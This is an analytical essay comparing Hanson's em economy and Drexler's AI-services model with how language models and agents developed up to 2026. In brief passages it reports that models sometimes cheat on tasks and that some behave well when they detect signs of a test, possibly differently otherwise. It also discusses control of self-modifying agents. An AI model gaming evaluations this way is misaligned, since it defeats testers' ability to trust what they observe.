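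Restrepo proves that as compute grows without limit, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but total wages end up no lower than before AI. If a small, representative group of workers left and carried on as in the old economy, they would produce as much per person as before. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, their leaving would raise total output, which can't happen in a market that already uses everyone efficiently.

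The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But workers who leave the AI economy also need land, energy and machinery, and would have to outbid it for them. Epoch AI bases the pessimistic case on this, arguing that if AI workers multiply much faster than railways and other physical capital, each extra worker adds less to output and human wages crash. The disagreement is largely about how fast everything other than AI can grow. The record since 2020 can't settle it, because AI doesn't yet do most jobs.

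The falling price of AI work lowers the most that people can earn from any task that AI does equally well. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling, but nobody knows how low it will go.

### What an hour of emulated work would cost

The hardware cost of an em is now possible to estimate roughly. A human brain emulation running at normal speed would need something like 10,000 to 40,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, mainly because the chips have to hold the state of trillions of synapses in memory. At a cloud rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the bill is:

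10,000 chips × $2 = $20,000 an hour

40,000 chips × $2 = $80,000 an hour

An eight-hour day would cost between $160,000 and $640,000, before counting any of the cost of the scan.

In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics (*TheoPhysEval*). The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. An em physicist would cost at least 53,000 times as much as the language model if a problem takes a full day, and at least 6,600 times as much if it takes an hour.

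This comparison somewhat favors the language model, because the problems were well defined, while a physicist's job includes working out which problems are worth spending a day on. But no plausible correction would eliminate a gap of several thousand times.

An em would also cost 100 to 400 times as much as a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. If the price of computing halves every two years, the rate Hanson used in his growth model, ems would take another 13 to 17 years to match the professional's cost. So a perfect scan tomorrow would not start the em economy. Hardware could well be cheap enough by the 2040s, but ems would then have to compete with that decade's language models.

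Some economists doubt that language models are cheap. TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026) reports that Hanke, who teaches at Johns Hopkins, thinks AI costs more than hiring humans. He may well be right about some long, messy jobs today. But high cost is an odd thing to rely on when prices fall 13-fold a year, because a job that costs ten times as much with AI as with a person this year would cost less with AI next year, provided AI can do it at all.

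### Few originals, short lives and bought speed

In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one human. A slightly better lawyer can take nearly the whole market when nothing limits the number of copies. Language models are even more concentrated, with a handful of developers supplying the models behind most AI use and each offering only a few versions at a time. One reason is that the training term in Hanson's formula is enormous for a leading model but tiny per user once millions share it. Another is that the same language model can draft a contract and then debug a program, whereas a human mind needs years to learn law or engineering, so ems would need many specialised clans.

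The prediction held in a changed form, but it doesn't help much in deciding between multipolar and single-winner scenarios, because the winning AI in single-winner scenarios also makes many copies of itself.

Hanson expected "spurs" to do most em work. These are copies that start work in the morning and end or retire when the day is over. An em that works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for all twenty-four, so a copy that ends after its shift costs a third as much per hour worked. But whatever the spur learned is lost. People use language models in a similar way. Each new instance starts from the same trained weights, works on one conversation or task, and stops.

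A language model doesn't need sleep, so the threefold saving doesn't apply. Developers instead end an instance because it has no more work and someone else can use the hardware. The disadvantage still applies, because a finished conversation doesn't change the model's weights unless the developer later trains on it. Users therefore save notes and files for the next instance to read.

Ending a copy also needs less justification when the copy is a language model. Hanson had to explain why ems would accept it, and argued that they would see it as choosing not to remember part of their life. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes his comparison with deleting one copy of a piece of software, and the reviewer responds, "Really?" Ending a copy of a language model usually is just deleting a copy of software, although people who think such systems may have experiences would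 object.

*The Age of Em* describes a way for one em to prove to another that "you'd agree with me if you knew what I know". Each em sends a spur, a short-lived copy of itself, into a sealed "safe", where one spur explains a secret to the other. Only a single yes or no comes out before both spurs end. This idea might work better with today's language models than it would have with ems. Two companies could do something similar by letting a model read both sides' confidential documents, give one answer and stop. The companies would have to trust the model's developer and whoever runs the hardware, whereas an em would trust the verdict because its own copy gave it.

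The match is weakest on speed. Hanson thought that the cost of running an emulation would be proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster, and that a typical emulation would run a thousand times faster than a person. Today's chips couldn't do this at any price. An emulation has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all its chips have to synchronise after each update. At a thousand times human speed, each update would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, but a signal takes about ten times that long to go between two chips and back. With current connections, the limit is closer to five times human speed.

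Language models write one word at a time, so adding chips speeds them up only up to a point. It is much easier to spend the money on running more copies in parallel, or on letting one copy work longer on a better answer. Hanson predicted that fast ems would become a higher class and drift apart culturally from slow ones. That prediction depends on minds living among each other at different speeds, and nothing like that has appeared.

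### Fast growth and living on capital

In the book, Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines. His older growth model, with numbers he called conservative, predicts slower growth. Machine workers cut the doubling time of the world economy from 16 years to 18 months, or to 27 months if people keep some jobs that only humans can do. The argument depends on copying and hardware, so it applies to language models as well as to ems. It also depends on machines replacing people in nearly all work, and it can't be tested until that happens.

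Caplan thought this was the book's craziest claim. According to Hanson's summary in *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan expected zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources to slow growth, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. His objection also applies to the data centres that run language models.

Hanson forecast that few people could earn a wage in competition with ems. Most would have to live on stocks, bonds, real estate or patents, rather like retirees today. Humans' share of total wealth would shrink, but their wealth would grow quickly in absolute terms. This forecast is also untested, because employment is near a record high. In his growth model, however, wages can keep rising with the economy even after machines do everything else, if the owners of capital want some services specifically from humans. Imas and Trammell make a similar point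 about work that people value because a human does it, such as art and personal care. No one knows how large this part of the economy could become.

Hanson has long proposed that workers insure themselves against the job losses that his scenario could bring. First someone defines an event, such as labour force participation falling from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. A fund then buys a broad mix of assets and splits each into two claims, one that pays if the event happens by a set date and one that pays if it doesn't. Workers buy the first and investors buy the second. Because exactly one of the two will pay, the fund takes no risk. Covering a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly chance of losing it would cost about $300 a year.

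The proposal doesn't depend on when people expect the event to happen, since a lower risk just makes the insurance cheaper. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that mass unemployment could still damage society in ways that hurt the insured. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people were insured. He admits he hasn't yet persuaded anyone worried about AI to set it up, and US regulation may stop firms from selling such claims to ordinary workers.

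### Caplan's five pages

In a post on Econlib, Caplan reported that he and Hanson agreed almost completely that intelligent machines would earn only their subsistence while humans consumed well above theirs. They disagreed about the character of the workers. In a later Econlib post (2016), Caplan argued that the whole analysis depends on which people get copied. If employers copied the most docile people and treated the copies as slaves, he wrote, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong.

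Hanson thought docility mattered little for most of the book, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. A random number generator chose pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan went through them passage by passage and lowered his estimate to 80% wrong. He accepted that firms could displace weaker ones by copying whole productive teams. He rejected the prediction that most ems would live in a few gigantic cities, partly because telecommuting hadn't had much effect on cities so far. He also saw no reason for ems to form clans, since docile ems would belong to their owners' teams.

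Hanson made his own count of the results in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He found 23 quoted passages and set aside four that he thought Caplan had misread, declined to judge or disputed only over a word. Caplan had accepted seven of the other 19 and disagreed with 12, so Hanson was 63% wrong by Caplan's judgments. Six of the 12 disagreements came from the assumption of docility, and Hanson calculated that he would be 31% wrong without it.

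That last figure treats all six passages as correct. Excluding them gives six errors in 13, or 46%. Caplan was also generous in accepting three of the seven passages he agreed with, since he called them "very vague", so the score depends heavily on who is judging.

Hanson replied that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and that he had found no research suggesting otherwise. He also pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would come from people who either expected decent treatment or died against their will. Caplan argued in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them into obedience.

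Language models have turned out much closer to Caplan's workers. Developers train them to follow instructions, so nobody had to find a docile human to copy. The models belong to companies and are productive even though they own and earn nothing. They sometimes refuse tasks or cheat on them, so "docile" is too strong. Hanson may still be right about ems, since his evidence came from human workers and he applied it to copies of humans, but that evidence gives little guidance about workers whose motives come from training.

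### What has no counterpart

In 2026 Hanson gave a talk on *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. In an undated interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed how ems compare with language models, the prospect of full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years, and why chess and routine benchmarks poorly predict how AI will perform in the economy. The employment figures are consistent with his point about benchmarks. But a day of expert physics work by a language model now costs less than a cup of coffee, so 60 to 90 years seems very long for desk work.

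Much of the book doesn't apply to language models. Ems grow mentally inflexible after a few subjective centuries, then retire to a slow and therefore cheap life of leisure. Companies withdraw language models because better ones have replaced them, and the old models have no savings to live on. Ems trust their clans more than we trust our families, and the clans invest and negotiate for their members and give them life advice. Instances of the same language model share weights, but they have no common property to manage and no family to be loyal to. Hanson could use research on human workers to predict ems' marriages, religion and politics because ems remember a human childhood, whereas language models have only read about childhood.

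Hanson's prediction about testing is at least one odd exception. He expected ems to agree to occasional tests in simulations they couldn't tell from reality, and he expected an em in any unusual situation to suspect a test and behave especially well. Developers now test language models in invented situations, and some models generate remarks that they are probably being tested. Hanson thought suspicion would make ems more reliable, but the similar behavior in language models is a nuisance for testers, because a model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test may behave differently when it doesn't.

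## Many specialised services or a few general models

An em could learn any job a person can, because it would start as a copy of a person. Drexler's AI services model describes many narrower systems, none of which has to be generally intelligent by itself.

### How services add up to general intelligence

Drexler started from research and development. Engineers build a system for a task, test it, release it, study its mistakes and release a better version. Each of these steps is also a task, so AI can gradually take it over. Drexler therefore treated building new services as another service. A collection of services that includes this one can handle a job nobody has automated yet by building a system for it. In a 2018 talk, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

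One of his main examples was translation. A translation service takes a text in one language, returns it in another, and then stops. Knowing history and chemistry would help it translate texts about them, but he thought developers who optimised it for quality and cost would get a system that used this knowledge only for translating. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) imagined a superintelligent Google Translate that easily handles multilingual puns but is still just a translation app.

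Drexler pictured the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A computer would describe every task and every service with a list of numbers, called a vector, and give each task to the service with the closest vector. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, one for language and one for chemistry (real ones have hundreds, and these values are invented). The task of translating a chemistry textbook is (0.8, 0.6), a translation service is (1, 0) and a chemistry service is (0, 1). The task's similarity is 0.8 to the translation service and 0.6 to the chemistry service, so it goes to the translation service. A task that no existing service covers goes to the service that builds services, which takes longer and costs more.

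This picture combines a business claim, that people would buy and use AI as bounded services, with an engineering claim, that each service would rest on its own specialised system. Drexler committed himself fairly clearly to the engineering claim. He wrote that services such as translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer hacking "will or readily could be" built as "substantially distinct computational systems", each making use of narrower systems.

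### Selling access to a model

In June 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced an API that accepted text and returned text. OpenAI contrasted it with most AI systems, which had been designed for one use. According to Gilbane's *OpenAI releases API for a general purpose text in text out interface* (2020), customers could "program" the model by showing it a few examples, or train it further for a particular task.

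VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reports that OpenAI at first gave API access only to qualified customers, who paid nothing for the first two months. Reddit and the study app Quizlet were among those that had tried it before the launch. ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* says OpenAI released the model privately to control who used it and to fund its other research.

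An API customer gets the model's answers, and often the right to build a product on them, but not the weights, so it can't copy the model, look inside it, or run it on its own machines. The customer's text has to pass through the provider's computers, and the provider can change its prices, refuse a use it dislikes, or withdraw the model. Even a version the customer has paid to train further usually stays with the provider.

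A few months after the API's launch, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products, while everyone else still had only ordinary API access. By then, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API.

By 2026, selling access to models was a very large business. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 without selling advertisements, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its models.

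Drexler was right that AI would be sold as services, but he deserves only moderate credit. As he noted, most AI in use in 2019 already took that form, and cloud companies were advertising "AI as a service". The outcome is better evidence about whether a leading project would act like UberTool, Hanson's imaginary firm that keeps its best tools to itself. Anyone who expected that should be somewhat surprised that OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of describing it. They shouldn't be very surprised, though, because a project could sell access for years and stop shortly before a takeoff.

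### Why one model could do so many jobs

In 2020, OpenAI sold a single model that could attempt almost any task in written English, which is hard to reconcile with the engineering claim.

Developers first train such a model on a huge and varied collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

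loss = −log p(next word, given the words before it)

The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the word that comes next. A network predicts the next word of a chemistry textbook better if it has learned some chemistry, and the same goes for French novels and computer programs. The network stores all of this learning in one set of weights.

Prompting is the cheapest way to adapt the model to a particular job. The user writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the weights don't change. In fine-tuning, a developer changes the weights by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples of the job, such as contracts paired with good summaries. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This is useful when an answer is easier to check than to write,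 as with a program that must pass a set of tests.

Drexler had doubted that anything like this would work well. He saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system on very different tasks when researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games. He also thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating English into French.

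Drexler's report described a single translation network that Google had trained on 12 language pairs. It came reasonably close to the best dedicated systems, although it had no more parameters than a model for one pair. The network represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever language they were in. Drexler used this research to argue that a system can have broad knowledge and still stick to a narrow task, but it was also an early sign that one general model could do the work of several specialised ones.

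In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, his response to Drexler's report, Hanson quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thought recent research showed that training a whole system at once works better than assembling it from designed parts. Another critic in the post argued that if many services need similar faculties, merging them will probably be more efficient. General models won for roughly this reason. A system for summarising contracts and a system for answering customers both need grammar, common sense and a lot of background facts. A system trained only on contracts would learn these things badly, because examples of any single task are scarce. General text is plentiful, and a system trained on it can learn them once and use them for every task.

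*Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay Drexler published in *AI Prospects* in June 2025, adds that building a good specialised model takes someone who knows what the specialists need and can choose the training data and judge the results. People with this expertise work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and few of them can train a neural network. AI companies had plenty of money but few such specialists, so it was easier for them to make the general model bigger.

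The engineering claim failed for work done in language and code. General models now translate, prove theorems and find security holes, tasks that Drexler expected to need substantially distinct systems. He also suggested that a system for theoretical physics might struggle unless it could call on a separate one with mathematical skills. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, solved nearly all of Chandra and colleagues' physics problems.

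The claim was more accurate outside language. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler notes that leading speech recognition models had at most about 2 billion parameters, and leading robot control models about 0.1 billion, while the strongest general models had hundreds of billions or more. Most of the smaller systems did one kind of job.

### Drexler's review and Barnett's objection

In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He thought its abstract picture of AI development fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged from anything he'd anticipated. He said he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models showed how one general technology could provide many different services. He also accepted that language models considerably weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex to be practical,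 though they didn't quite defeat it.

He then argued that general models make it easier to build specialised ones. A company that wants a legal assistant can use legal documents and instructions to adapt a model that already reads well, which is far less work than starting from nothing. The adapted version may also be cheaper to run and more reliable at its job than the original.

I think this is right, but it describes a different kind of specialisation. Google Translate in 2019 couldn't write a poem about a user's cat, because it had never learned how. A translation service built on a general model probably can, and it stays on its task only because of its instructions and training, which users sometimes get around. Drexler's safety argument allowed for broad knowledge inside a bounded service, so the change doesn't refute it, but it makes the boundary easier to cross. The change matters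 more once services become agents.

It is also hard to call the overall fit good, because Drexler defined services by what they do and left open how they work inside. By that definition, nearly any AI that people pay for counts as a service, whether it runs on a thousand separate systems or on one, so almost no outcome could contradict the model. The predictions that could have turned out wrong are in the passages where he described separate systems.

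The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, writing in the same year, thought the report was missing the idea of a foundation model. He read it as suggesting that developers would train a model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. Training each model from scratch is affordable when models are small, but extremely wasteful when a good model takes an enormous amount of compute.

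Barnett illustrated the point with invented costs. Suppose that automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it costs another $1 billion for each task. The two methods cost the same for one task. For 100 tasks the totals are:

separate training: 100 × $1 trillion = $100 trillion

shared training: $999 billion + (100 × $1 billion) = $1.099 trillion

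Automation spreads slowly from one task to the next when each task requires separate training, but when tasks share training, almost none are automated until the general model works. Many then become cheap to automate at about the same time.

Barnett also concluded that, because few companies can pay the initial cost, a market with thousands of AI services may depend on a handful of developers. He considered this compatible with Drexler's model but thought it greatly changed what one should expect from it. Services built on the same base model may also share its faults, so a hidden flaw could appear in a hospital's system and a bank's system at once. However, a small number of developers should be easier to oversee.

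It is hard to say how many AIs there are when one model can run as millions of copies. Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge system. A reader objected that millions of copies of GPT-4 are the same model with the same memories and largely the same values, which he thought was much closer to the single system Yudkowsky had expected. Barnett replied that the copies had no shared plan and that each was a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described. Both descriptions of GPT-4 were fair, but the number of independent developers probably matters more than the number of copies for judging whether the world is multipolar, since one developer can retrain or withdraw all the copies of its model.

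### Cyc and the importance of knowledge

Hanson expected AI to need many parts and a great deal of knowledge, and in 2008 he praised Cyc, a project that was trying to supply the knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 as a database of common-sense facts in a logical notation. An entry might connect "Bob" to "engineer" by the relation "works as", and a program would draw conclusions from long chains of such entries. The database eventually grew to about 25 million entries.

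Lenat's earlier program, EURISKO, could modify its own rules for making discoveries, but it kept stalling after a promising start. He concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to read and ask questions for itself. Hanson found this plausible. He admired the size and integration of Cyc's database, and said that if knowledge was nearly as important as Lenat thought, anyone with a serious AI project should want to import it. He also argued that programs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before programs able to use ordinary human writing, because Cyc was much easier to parse.

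A commenter on Hanson's post asked whether anyone was really imagining an AI that would skip curated databases and learn directly from Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in roughly this way, mostly on web pages, plus Wikipedia and collections of books.

Yudkowsky had explained at the time why he expected Cyc to fail. He suggested replacing every English name in the database with a random code and seeing what the program could still do. It could still check whether some sets of statements were consistent, but the code that replaced "engineer" would be connected only to the other codes that somebody had thought to link to it. Ordinary writing, by contrast, shows how people use a word in millions of situations, including many that nobody would think to enter as facts. Cyc also depended on human labour, so it gained relatively little as computers got cheaper, whereas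 a neural network could be trained on more text with every improvement in hardware.

The expectation about hand-entered knowledge failed. By 2011 Hanson himself allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or content in the wrong format.

More generally, he argued that what an AI knows matters more than its architecture, the design of the system that does the learning. This was partly right. Language models from competing developers have broadly similar designs, and developers work hard to choose the training text. In a review of the debate, 1a3orn noted that Google's PaLM 2 paper credited 18 people for the section on data, more than for the section on architecture.

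The best early evidence against Hanson came from Go. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength by playing only against itself, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that accumulated human knowledge counts for little. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools could improve quickly without it. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, which is messier than Go, did start from human games. Language models now also learn by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, so not all of their skill comes from human writing, but they start this only after training on an enormous amount of human text. Architecture also mattered. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, dates only from 2017, and older designs used large computers much less efficiently.

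Hanson's expectation about the internal structure of AI systems fared similarly. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he called it a vast exaggeration to conclude from recent successes that much larger systems would have little internal structure. He compared AI services to firms, which make for themselves whatever has to be closely coordinated with their main business and buy the rest, and therefore seldom grow to dominate everything. For language, the same comparison suggests that a developer does better to make everything in one training run. Nearly every task draws on grammar and background knowledge at every step, and nobody has found a convenient way to buy another company's knowledge of chemistry and plug it into a network. A transformer consists mostly of one kind of layer repeated many times, and its designers don't assign topics to the layers.

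### Whether specialisation is returning

Drexler argued in 2025 that specialised models were about to become much more important. His argument in *Orchestrating Intelligence* rests on the cost of training, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Developers usually increase the text in line with the parameters, so cost grows with the square of a model's size. For the price of one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train

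(500 ÷ 50)² = 100 models with 50 billion parameters each

or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. The hundred models would have ten times as many parameters in total as the single large one, and each would be much cheaper to run.

But by the same arithmetic, each of the hundred models is trained on a tenth as much text as the large one, so together they use ten times as much. If most of this is the same general text, much of their extra capacity goes to learning the same things. If it is different, somebody has to find a great deal of good specialised text. Drexler acknowledged that specialisation has costs beyond computing and that results had been limited so far. He expected AI assistants to help doctors and materials scientists build their own models, which would remove part of the obstacle.

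Some small specialised models do exist, and one of Drexler's examples is ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters. Its developers built it by further training a general model from the French company Mistral. This supports Drexler's point that generality makes specialisation easier, and Barnett's point that specialised models would be derived from a few general ones.

Routing between models is also common, and saves money. Say that a small model costs $1 per thousand requests and a large one $20, and that the small one can handle 80% of requests (invented numbers). Sending everything to the large model costs $20 per thousand. With perfect routing the cost is

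(0.8 × $1) + (0.2 × $20) = $4.80

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer. Both are general models, and the choice depends largely on how hard the request seems. In Drexler's scenario of specialised services, by contrast, a chemistry question would go to a chemistry service.

Specialisation also occurs inside individual models. Drexler's 2019 report described a Google translation network with thousands of small sub-networks, called experts, and a component that picked a few of them for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the experts came to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning the specialities. Many large language models now have such layers because they let a model hold more knowledge without using all its parameters for every word. Drexler was right that specialisation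 would emerge and save computation. But the experts are trained together and sold as one model, so other companies can't compete with individual experts or combine them.

Drexler's picture fits best where a general model coordinates other software. Biomni, which a Stanford group presented in 2025, uses a language model to direct 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. In 2019 Drexler predicted that neural networks would use conventional programs like this, for instance to simulate physical systems or do symbolic mathematics. He now says that generality has become a specialty, with large models working out what a task requires and delegating parts of it. The structure that he and Hanson expected has therefore partly arrived, but with a general model at its centre. However, only some of Biomni's packages contain AI models, and the system needs a capable general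 model to choose which tool to use.

Researchers still disagree about whether AI systems should be specialised or general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) calls for more specialisation, which suggests that specialised systems do not yet dominate. Specialised models also have to compete with each new general model. If the cost of a given level of general ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, a specialised model that is ten times cheaper than an equally good general model loses that advantage in about eleven months, unless its developers rebuild it on a newer base model.

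## Task-bound services or autonomous agents

A general model can still be a bounded service that answers one request and stops. Drexler's report also covers AI that continues to act after completing a request, in a chapter called "AGI agents offer no compelling value" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). The chapter makes this claim only about agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals in the world. Drexler expected people to build agents with stable, limited jobs, and he counted those as services too.

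### Why Drexler saw little demand for agents

Drexler started from what buyers want. A hospital wants a patient looked after and an army wants an opponent disarmed, and neither needs a machine with aims of its own. Drexler thought that scientific curiosity would push some researchers towards human-like agents, but that the much stronger forces of military and economic competition would not.

His next premise is that services can do all the work an agent can. He reasons that the service that builds services can supply any missing skill and another can coordinate the rest, so the user sees a single system. This premise, like the services model as a whole, is close to true by definition, because we can relabel anything an agent does as a service.

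Drexler's premises about control and difficulty are easier to test. Developers can train a component, test it and then freeze it, so the buyer gets the version that passed. They can also limit the information it receives, restart it from a saved state, and have independently built systems criticise its proposals. They lose much of this control if an agent can modify itself. One reader of Drexler's 2023 review pointed out that such an agent would fail a military acceptance test, because nobody could be sure that the delivered product was still the one that had been tested. Drexler also thought that a self-modifying agent would need conceptual breakthroughs, while services would grow out of ordinary engineering. On his premises, an agent would be riskier and harder to build than services, and would offer nothing extra.

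He still expected somebody to build one "unless actively prevented", because so many people wanted to. Another reader thought he had also underrated the incentives, because the owner of an agent that earns money by any available means, with almost no supervision, could get very rich. Services could do everything useful that such an agent does for the economy, but someone who only wants more money would still have a reason to build the agent. Drexler's own report describes money-maximising agents as a particularly difficult problem, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the incentives to build them are weak.

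### Gwern's case for agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work like Google Maps, calculating the best action and displaying it for a person to accept or reject. Gwern calls such a system a tool AI, and one that takes the action itself an agent AI.

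The economic part of Gwern's reply uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the time that the machine's part takes, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If a human trader's approval takes half the time, p is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed of trading. As the software improves, keeping a person in the process gives up more of the speed that full automation would allow.

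The person may also start adding errors. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because a human on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square. Gwern expected regulation and fear of disasters to slow the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure to adopt them would never go away.

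Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its data can learn much faster than one that takes whatever it gets. Suppose a system must find the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it picks doses at random, it needs about a thousand tests. If it always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, it needs only ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. He applied the same reasoning to how long a network should compute and which documents it should consult. He also gave a short proof that an agent can't do worse than a tool, since it can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

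The early evidence went against this second argument. GPT-3 learned from a fixed collection of text without choosing any of it, and it knew far more than any system trained by trial and error. The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that agents are useful, but that most of the capability comes from training on static data. From late 2024, developers relied much more on reinforcement learning, and models learned to decide how long to work on a problem and when to look something up, much as Gwern had described. He also wrote in his essay that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. This fits fairly well with how developers now combine the two kinds of training.

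### From chat to week-long tasks

Turning a language model into an agent takes little extra software. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a command, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the program stops it. Within weeks of the API's launch in June 2020, somebody connected GPT-3 to a command line and tried to make it run by itself.

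ChatGPT could not browse the web or run code when it came out in 2022. OpenAI added both abilities in 2023, and in 2024 it added a memory that carries facts from one conversation to the next. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. In 2025 both companies sold agents that could research a report or work on a program for a long time without help.

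METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. With a horizon of 40 hours and b set to 1 for simplicity, the agent would succeed at 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

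The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not the time the agent spends on it, which is usually several times shorter than a human's. It also doesn't show how much an agent's success varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third.

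The length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has grown very fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. In January she had guessed that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

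METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling every 3.6 months. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings.

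The speed of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a measured horizon of one 40-hour week could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

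Agents still do worse when a task needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models were borderline on this work, though, whereas models a year earlier had clearly fallen short. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

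These figures support Gwern's economic argument, since people have more reason to hand over a whole week's work as agents get better at it. They provide much less evidence about Drexler's open-ended agents, because METR built its original tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. An agent with a very long time horizon on those tasks could still be a service that finishes its job and stops.

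Consumer agents are harder to reconcile with Drexler's view. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta sells a competing agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). People want software that acts for them without waiting for each instruction, but there is no sign yet that they want it to modify itself or choose its own purposes.

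### Drexler's later assessments

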